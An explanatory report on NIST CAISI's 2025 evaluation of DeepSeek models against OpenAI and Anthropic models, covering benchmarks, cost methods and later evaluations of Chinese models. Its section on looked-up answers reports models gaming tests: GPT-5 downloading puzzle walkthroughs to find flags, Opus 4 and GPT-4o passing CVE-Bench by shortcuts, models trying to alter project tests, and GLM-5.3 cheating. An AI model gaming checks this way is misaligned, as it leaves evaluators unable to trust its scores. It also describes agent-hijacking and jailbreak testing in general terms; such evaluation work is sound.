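# The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's AI models (NIST CAISI)

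## Who ran the evaluation, which models it tested and how

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. All seven are large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text and can write code or operate other software. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security. NIST reported in its press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that the best US model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, and that one US model cost 35% less for comparable work. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow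 instructions that an attacker had planted in the material it was working on. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US models. NIST said that DeepSeek lagged in adoption too, although downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and warned that the models' shortcomings may pose a risk to developers, consumers and US national security.

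### CAISI and its mandate

NIST is the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It does not regulate companies. CAISI began there as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in late 2023. NIST announced that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for work on training models from human feedback, as the institute's head of AI safety. The institute drafted guidelines for developers, tested models before release with its British counterpart, and in San Francisco helped launch an international network of similar bodies. According to NIST, Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025.

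CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in response to America's AI Action Plan, the strategy that the White House published in July 2025. According to NIST, the plan directs CAISI to research frontier models (the most capable ones) from China and publish evaluations of them. NIST also lists four subjects for CAISI to assess: the capabilities of US and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using an adversary's AI. The DeepSeek report follows this list closely, with chapters on hijacking and jailbreaking (vulnerabilities), a chapter on political narratives (influence), and download counts (adoption).

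CAISI also has a promotional task. On the office's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses a later name, NIST says that the office will represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, help ensure US dominance of international standards, and sign voluntary agreements with private developers. CAISI was already working with OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it compared with DeepSeek's. OpenAI has written that their partnership on the security of AI agents was "already directly benefitting" its users. None of this makes a benchmark score wrong, but it is a reason to examine which comparisons CAISI chose, and how the government presented them, separately from the scores.

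### DeepSeek and the alarm over R1

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. It publishes its main models as *open-weight* models, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines as models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine a model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without using the developer's app or its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

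On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. One insider recalled in From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* that DeepSeek had not come up in Washington at all in 2024, and that late January "was when everything changed". Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, told the House science committee that he was stunned by how fast China had caught up, and called the release the "Sputnik moment" he had feared.

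DeepSeek's low price was part of the shock. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who also testified to the committee, explained that its design reached high performance with less hardware and energy, and its training methods needed little human annotation. This was awkward for a US policy that relied on restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Disruption* (2025), written within days of the release, called R1 the clearest failure yet of US policy towards China. Tim Fist, by contrast, testified that Washington still had leverage because DeepSeek ran on chips from the American firm NVIDIA and built on American research. These arguments left open what the model could do and how safe it was for an American company to build on, and CAISI took up those questions eight months later.

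### The seven models

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Yes |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | May 2025 | Yes |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | August 2025 | No |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Yes |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | No |

R1-0528 is an update of R1, named for its date, 28 May. In DeepSeek's own figures, which NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model, the update raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 87.5%. CAISI also tested V3.1, which belongs to DeepSeek's general-purpose line. It did not test the original V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and whose base version was used to build R1, as Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes. Nor did it test V3.2-Exp, which came out in the same week as CAISI's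 report. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) remarked that this newer model might make some of the results moot.

The headline figures describe different DeepSeek models. Those on capability and cost are for V3.1, which CAISI judged the best performer. The "12 times" and "94%" figures are for R1-0528, which it judged the most secure.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship at the time, and GPT-5-mini was a smaller, cheaper version. Opus 4 was Anthropic's large model, released that spring. CAISI calls the four US models its reference models, but in the security tests it uses US "frontier" models to mean only GPT-5 and Opus 4.

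Like all the DeepSeek models in the comparison, gpt-oss is open-weight, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of the other three US models private. The difference matters most for safety. *Model-level* safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. *System-level* safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model, such as a second program that screens requests for signs of bomb-making. A download includes only the first kind. In the *gpt-oss model card*, published with the release, OpenAI warns that businesses may need to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections around its hosted products, and that it cannot revoke access once the weights are out. A weakness that DeepSeek's models share with gpt-oss may therefore come from open release in general, but open release can't explain why DeepSeek's models fail where gpt-oss holds up.

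### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself. Ticong (2025) writes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested all seven models by running their weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs. This can be true only of the models with public weights, which do not include GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI reached the closed models through their providers' interfaces.

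CAISI has split its testing this way since, and describes the method most fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a later Chinese model. For that report, it downloaded the Chinese models' weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs. It sent no queries to DeepSeek's API or to other companies that host DeepSeek's models, and it cautioned that tests through those channels might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

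An evaluator that runs a model itself may use the wrong settings and depress its scores. In later reports, CAISI guards against this by first reproducing a score that the developer has published. The same check can be made for the 2025 evaluation on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 and 81.0% for R1-0528, according to NVIDIA's page, and CAISI measured 72.6% and 81.3%. The downloaded models therefore performed about as DeepSeek had reported, at least on plain question-answering. CAISI reprinted many of its scores for the DeepSeek models in its November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, published that December.

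In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay hostile to the evaluation, Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, distinguishes three ways to use DeepSeek. A person can use DeepSeek's own app or API, which sends their prompts to servers in China. A company can download the weights and keep everything on its own machines. Or it can rent the model from a third-party host, whose privacy rules and filters then apply. CAISI's tests reproduce the second case, so they don't measure what DeepSeek does with users' data. Hartford himself accepts that this is a real concern for anyone who sends DeepSeek sensitive material.

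CAISI also did not test any filters that DeepSeek places around its own service. Such filters might block some of the malicious requests that the bare model answers, but they might also add censorship. The Internet Governance Project had observed in January that DeepSeek's app would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square, while anyone could modify the open model. Because CAISI did not use DeepSeek's service, the political slant it measured must come from the model itself, as Ticong points out.

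The set-up is also uneven, because a closed model that CAISI reaches through an API may come with the provider's filters switched on, while a downloaded model comes with none. In its 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI says it had the filters on the closed US models disabled for the capability tests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, but left them on for the security and safeguard tests, to match what the public gets. It added no filters to the Chinese models, because a self-hosting company would start without them. If CAISI tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 the same way in 2025, its security figures compare the products as customers would get them, which is useful to a company choosing between them. The figures are weaker evidence of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. For that question, gpt-oss is the better comparison because it comes without OpenAI's filters.

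### The 19 benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models take the same test. CAISI used 19, of which NIST counts 13 as performance benchmarks. Those 13 cover four domains, and 11 of them appear below.

| Domain | Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | Attacks on known flaws in web software |
| Cyber | Cybench | Puzzles from hacking competitions |
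| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Real faults reported in public code projects |
| Software engineering | Breakpoint | Repair of deliberately damaged code |
| Science and knowledge | MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects |
| Science and knowledge | MMMLU | General-knowledge questions in many languages |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions |
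| Science and knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by specialists |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Problems from the Stanford Math Tournament |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Problems from a mock competition |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Problems from a Princeton competition |

The knowledge and mathematics tests mostly need a single answer. In the cyber and software-engineering tests, the model works as an *agent*, using tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many steps and reading the result of each step before choosing the next. An agent's score depends partly on the program that connects the model to its tools and on how much text the tester lets it process. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI's software-engineering scores were lower than some developers' own scores,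 and that CAISI attributed this to differences in agent set-up, budget and tools, chance, and variations in the data. Agent scores are therefore best compared within CAISI's own table, where they all come from the same tester.

The other six benchmarks cover security and political narratives. CAISI drew on AgentDojo, a public framework that simulates attacks, to test for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. It tested for *jailbreaking*, which means rewording a forbidden request so that the model complies, using malicious requests in fields such as hacking and harmful biology. It wrote its own test for political narratives because no standard one existed. Daily Security Review reports that this test had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

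Some of the 19 benchmarks are public and some are private. NIST says that CAISI built the private ones with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Keeping a test secret makes technical sense, because questions that circulate online can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Hartford objects that outsiders cannot reproduce or verify a secret benchmark. He is right, but this matters little for the performance results, because all eleven tests in the table are public and anyone with access to the models can repeat them. It matters more for the custom-built tests behind the security and narrative findings, on which the warning about national security mainly rests.

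CAISI called its results preliminary, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its acknowledgement that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The same passage includes a disclaimer that including a model in the report does not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general". This is much more cautious than Lutnick's announcement that American AI "dominates". According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also limited its findings to the domains it tested and conceded that its cost comparison depended on pairing V3.1 with a smaller US model of roughly similar ability.

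## Capability: how far DeepSeek trailed

DeepSeek trailed by much more on some kinds of task than on others. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, V3.1 came within about a point of the best US model. On the two hacking tests, it solved little more than half as many tasks as the best US model. The scores below come from CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which reprints results for eight of the 13 performance benchmarks and six of the seven models (GPT-5-mini is missing). Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

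| Domain | Test and what it asks | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench: attack a server through a known flaw | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cyber | Cybench: find a secret string in a hacking puzzle | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified: repair a real fault in a code project | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
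| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU: general knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| Science | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025: problems from a student tournament | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
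| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025: problems with whole-number answers | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. In CVE-Bench, the model must exploit one of these flaws and prove it by causing a specified effect on the target server, such as creating a particular file or making the server stop responding. In each of Cybench's 40 puzzles, the model must find and submit a secret string called the "flag". In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a code project and a user's description of a fault, and it passes if the project's tests succeed after its edits. The roughly 500 faults come from 12 widely used projects, including Django and matplotlib.

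Some of the other tests are small. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems and SMT has 58, so each problem is worth 3.3 points on OTIS-AIME and 1.7 on SMT. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks when the office later reviewed its logs, so each task is worth 6.7 points. Opus 4's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5 on that test is effectively a tie.

### What "over 20% more tasks" means

In its summary of the software engineering and cyber results, NIST wrote that the best US model "solves over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model. This could mean that the US model's score was over 20% higher in relative terms or over 20 percentage points higher, which are quite different gaps.

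| Test | Best US model | V3.1 | Gap in points | Extra tasks solved, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Opus 4, 66.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 82% |
| Cybench | GPT-5, 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4, 66.7 | 54.8 | 11.9 | 22% |

Read as a ratio, the claim is true of all three tests, though only barely for SWE-bench Verified, and it greatly understates the gap on the two hacking tests. Read as a difference in percentage points, it is true of both hacking tests but not of SWE-bench Verified. The three gaps average 25 points, so NIST may have meant an average.

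The best US model also changes from test to test. Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5 on every test gives a gap of 28.9 points on CVE-Bench and 33.5 on Cybench, but 8.2 on SWE-benchVerified, where GPT-5 solved 15% more tasks than V3.1. On that test, the headline figure therefore depends on using Opus 4 as the US model. CAISI did not reprint the scores for Breakpoint, its other software-engineering test, and a wide gap there could have raised the average for the domain.

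Chance is unlikely to explain any of these gaps. SWE-bench Verified has about 500 tasks, so a score on it has a standard error of about two points, and a 12-point gap is much larger than sampling error would normally produce. CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, too few to be strong evidence alone, but Cybench, with 40, gave almost the same result. NIST's summary also claims that the best US model won on "almost every benchmark". It won on all eight in the first table, so any exception must be among the five that CAISI did not reprint.

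### Where V3.1 came out ahead

Comparing V3.1 with the best US model on each test sets a high bar, because no single American model achieved all of those top scores. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three of the eight tests. It led by half a point on GPQA (a tie), four points on SMT (about two problems), and 10.9 points on OTIS-AIME. On OTIS-AIME, a competition mathematics test, GPT-5's lead over Opus 4, a model from another American company, was larger (25.2 points) than its lead over V3.1 (14.3).

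V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the open-weight American model, on six of the eight tests. It scored 54.8 to gpt-oss's 42.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which made it the better choice on CAISI's figures for a company that wanted to run a coding model on its own machines in autumn 2025. gpt-oss led on the two hacking tests, by 5.5 and 9.5 points, and scored higher than Opus 4 on Cybench. Open release therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's weakness in hacking, and neither does a general inability to work as an agent, since V3.1 did well at repairing code. Differences in what the developers trained their models on are a likelier cause, though CAISI's scores cannot confirm this.

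V3.1 earned the label "best DeepSeek model" mainly through its performance on agent tasks, especially on SWE-bench Verified, where it led R1-0528 by ten points. But R1-0528 matched V3.1 on MMLU-Pro and beat it on GPQA and SMT.

The press release also leaves out how fast DeepSeek was improving. Between R1 in January 2025 and V3.1 in August, its score rose from 16.7 to 40.0 on Cybench and from 25.4 to 54.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Its scores on the knowledge tests hardly changed, since R1 had already scored above 80% on both. The areas where DeepSeek trailed most in September were therefore among those where it had improved most during the year.

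### Scaffolds and token budgets

Testers call the program that connects a model to its tools a *scaffold*. It gives the model instructions, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and controls when the run ends. In its 2026 evaluations, CAISI used a standard scaffold, the ReAct agent from the testing toolkit Inspect, which alternates between reasoning and action. Developers can use scaffolds tuned to their own models, which probably helps explain why CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than theirs.

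A token is a word or a piece of one, and a tester's token budget limits how many a model may use on a task. Counting them is awkward for agents. At each step the scaffold normally sends the model the whole record of its work so far, so a model may read the same page of code fifty times. CAISI handles this with *weighted tokens*:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

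Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of new material, but reads 10 million in total because of repeated reading. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 492,000, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allowed for each SWE-bench Verified task in 2026. CAISI allowed a million for some harder tests. It defined the measure in an appendix to its 2025 DeepSeek report, although the budgets may have been different then.

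The token budget can change the results considerably. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tight limit lowers scores most for models that keep making progress over long runs, and wordy models reach it sooner. The wording of the instructions also matters. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommended, the scores were 5–10% lower.

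These caveats do not change CAISI's ranking of the models, but the scores do not show the best each model could do with a scaffold built for it. A standard scaffold may also suit some models better than others, and readers cannot tell from the published figures which ones, if any, it favoured.

### Models that looked up the answers

Two months after the DeepSeek report, CAISI published a review of cheating in its agent tests. For the review, staff used a language model to search the logs of past runs for solutions that violated the intent of the task, then checked the successful cases by hand.

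Many of the puzzles in Cybench come from old competitions whose entrants later posted their solutions online. CAISI's agents had internet access, and GPT-5 used it to download some of these walkthroughs, search them for text formatted like a flag and submit what it found. CAISI found three cases of this by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's earlier o3 and none by Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. It did not name V3.1 among the models it had checked.

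The finding matters because GPT-5's score on Cybench produced the largest gap in the comparison. Three tasks out of 40 would be worth 7.5 points, and subtracting them would leave GPT-5 at 66.0%, still 26 points ahead of V3.1. The true effect is probably smaller. A score of 73.5% is not a whole number of tasks out of 40, so CAISI must have run at least some tasks more than once, and a single tainted run would count for only part of a task. GPT-5 might also have solved some of the three legitimately. CAISI kept the 73.5% score in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published two weeks after the review.

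CVE-Bench automatically checks whether the required effect has appeared on the server, but several models found ways to cause the effect without using the intended flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and this was scored as a success. Opus 4, which had the top score, also found such shortcuts. CAISI did not name GPT-5 among the models that did, and GPT-5 scored almost the same as Opus 4, so DeepSeek's deficit on this test does not depend on Opus 4's shortcuts.

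The review cast the least doubt on the SWE-bench Verified scores. CAISI found no successful cheating on that benchmark by GPT-5, Opus 4 or R1-0528. All three tried to alter the project's tests on one or two tasks, but the scoring program restores the original tests before grading.

DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 also sometimes guessed at flags on Cybench, as did every other model in that part of the review, but no guess succeeded. GPT-5's advantage came partly from being better at finding things, which is a real ability but not the one Cybench is meant to measure. Chinese models have since shown the same behaviour. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 broke its instructions.

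### The dispute over private tests

The Cybench finding is relevant to Hartford's complaint that outsiders cannot verify a secret benchmark. Among the 2025 capability scores, the complaint applies mainly to CVE-Bench. CAISI ran its own version of this public test, combining some of the public tasks with private ones, so other testers can repeat part of the work but can't reproduce the scores of 66.7 and 36.7.

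The other tests in the first table are public, including the mathematics sets that CAISI itself compiled from competition problems. Daily Security Review wrongly describes all 19 benchmarks as capability tests.

A *held-out* test, whose tasks the tester keeps private, guards against looked-up answers like GPT-5's and against tasks leaking into training data, but readers have to trust the tester.

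This trade-off became more important in CAISI's later work. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and reported that the model looked better on the tests DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose. V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old by DeepSeek's figures, but with GPT-5, which was eight months old, by CAISI's. CAISI's suite included two held-out tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a set of its puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

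| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |

V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. Difficulty could explain the whole pattern, since the leading models score close together on the ageing public test and further apart on harder ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and fell just as far on PortBench. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, even though they are public. Training on the public software test may also have contributed to the pattern, but these scores cannot separate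 its effect from that of difficulty.

A critic might instead suspect that CAISI picked tests on which Chinese models do poorly. CAISI says it committed to its 2026 suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it did not cherry-pick that suite after the fact, but the statement does not cover the suite it used in 2025 or answer Hartford's point about reproducibility.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

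The 2025 report compared percentages. For V4 Pro, CAISI instead combined the results of many tests into one number and expressed the model's lag behind the US frontier as time, about eight months. The method derives from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which questions each student got right. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

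Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ succeeds half the time. Its odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. Models that took somewhat different tests can share one scale if the tests overlap enough to link them. For V4 Pro, CAISI fitted this statistical model to results from 35 AI models across 16 benchmarks.

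It then stretched the scale so that it resembles Elo ratings in chess, with 400 points standing for a tenfold difference in odds. Two hundred points are then worth a factor of about three. GPT-5.5 received 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460, and 10 to the power 460/400 is about 14, so GPT-5.5 had 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. The difference in success rates depends on how hard the task is:

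| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance, according to the model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same gap in capability thus produces nearly equal scores on easy tasks and very different scores on hard ones. CAISI's results roughly follow this pattern. V4 Pro scored 97% on OTIS-AIME and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, while on the hard hacking puzzles V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. The fit is loose, however. If V4 Pro solves a task 74% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 98% chance of solving it, but on SWE-bench Verified, where V4 Pro averaged 74%, GPT-5.5 averaged only 81%. One reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks that nearly every model can solve with tasks that almost none can.

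CAISI converts the gap in points into months by plotting the scores of each country's record-setting models against their release dates and fitting a straight line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro. American models had therefore gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that pace.

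The choice of tests is a much larger source of uncertainty. Four tests appear both in the score table for V4 Pro and in CAISI's reprinted scores for GPT-5, and V4 Pro has the higher score on every one:

| Test | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63 | 74 |
| GPQA | 87 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 | 92 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92 | 97 |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports, so small differences mean little. But if V4 Pro was no better than GPT-5 overall, the other tests must have lowered its score, and its weakest results were on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking puzzles. CAISI also weighted five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning in its score table, so it may have counted for as much as all the mathematics tests together. Another equally reasonable selection of tests could have changed the estimated lag by months.

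A single capability score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by subject. CAISI chose a version of the statistical model in which tasks differ only in difficulty, because it is the simplest and predicts well. V3.1, which was strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, would score as middling on this scale.

### What later tests found

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, three months after V3.1. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model to date but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That fits its results on Cybench (40.0, the same as V3.1) and SWE-bench Verified (56.2 against 54.8), but seems to understate its gain on CVE-Bench, where the score rose from 36.7 to 50.5. On SMT, K2 Thinking scored 93.1, higher than every other model in CAISI's table, including GPT-5.

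V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was eight months behind on capability, though CAISI found it cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on most tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In an assessment released a month later (NIST, 2026), CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. CAISI put its overall capabilities on a par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability on a par with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which implies lags of about six months overall and four months in hacking. Since May, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its test suite and added ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. That change may explain some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six.

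The British institute, UK AISI, reached similar figures for hacking with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese with American ones, and matches each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before. UK AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 successive steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when new. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

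CAISI described the hacking gap in percentages. The closest equivalent in months comes from UK AISI, which measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the period when all three DeepSeek models in CAISI's report came out. By mid-2026, the lag had shrunk to four to seven months.

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the leading models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on CAISI's cyber scale, but in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made one of the largest jumps that UK AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The next Chinese contender, Moonshot's Kimi K3, narrowed the gap only a little. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench and never gained full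 control of a target, which the strongest models did on about half of the 41 tasks. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes caution that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is unusually uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is the most recent Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it can build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they cite a CAISI assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Barry uses the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber tests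 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and places GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The gap may not keep closing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, citing US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). That would put Chinese developers back near the longer end of the range that UK AISI measured for 2025's open-weight models.

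## Cost: price per token and price per finished task

DeepSeek's reputation for low cost rested on what it spent to train its models and what it charged per token, and CAISI measured neither. For V3, the model on which R1 was built, DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours on GPUs (the chips that train and run models), worth $5.6 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found the number of hours close to what standard formulas predict for a model of that design. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that the extra training that produced R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that the V3 figure covers only the GPU time of the main training run and leaves out research and the full cost of owning the hardware. The developer bears all these costs, and users pay for them only through the prices it sets.

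Providers usually charge by the million tokens, with a higher price for output than for input. When V3.1 came out, Fortune (2025) described it as cheaper to run than many closed rivals, because its design activates only a fraction of its 685 billion parameters for each query.

CAISI measured *end-to-end cost*, the cost of all the tokens a model uses to complete a task. NIST reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 "to perform at a similar level" across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. V3.1 therefore cost about 54% more than GPT-5-mini (1 / 0.65 = 1.54), not 35% more, as MeriTalk reported. Tom's Hardware overgeneralized the saving to US models as a whole. NIST's own heading, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", is also too broad, because the comparison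 covered only one DeepSeek model and one US model.

### How CAISI calculates the cost of a task

CAISI explains its method in its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, where it compared that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It may have handled some details differently in 2025.

CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model left after it ruled out those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It calculated each model's token costs at the developer's list prices, then compared the models' average costs on each benchmark, counting only tasks that both solved. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so the V4 Pro costs are based on list prices rather than actual charges.

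The prices, in dollars per million tokens, were:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

*Cached* input is text that the provider has already processed in an earlier request and can reuse cheaply. It matters a great deal for agents, which reread so much. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads 9.6 million (invented counts). With V4 Pro, the run costs

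0.4 × $1.74 + 9.6 × $0.0145 + 0.2 × $3.48 = $1.53

and with GPT-5.4 mini it costs $1.92. If the providers charged the full input price for every reread token, the bills would be $18.10 and $8.40. The cache discount alone turns V4 Pro from more than twice as expensive into 20% cheaper.

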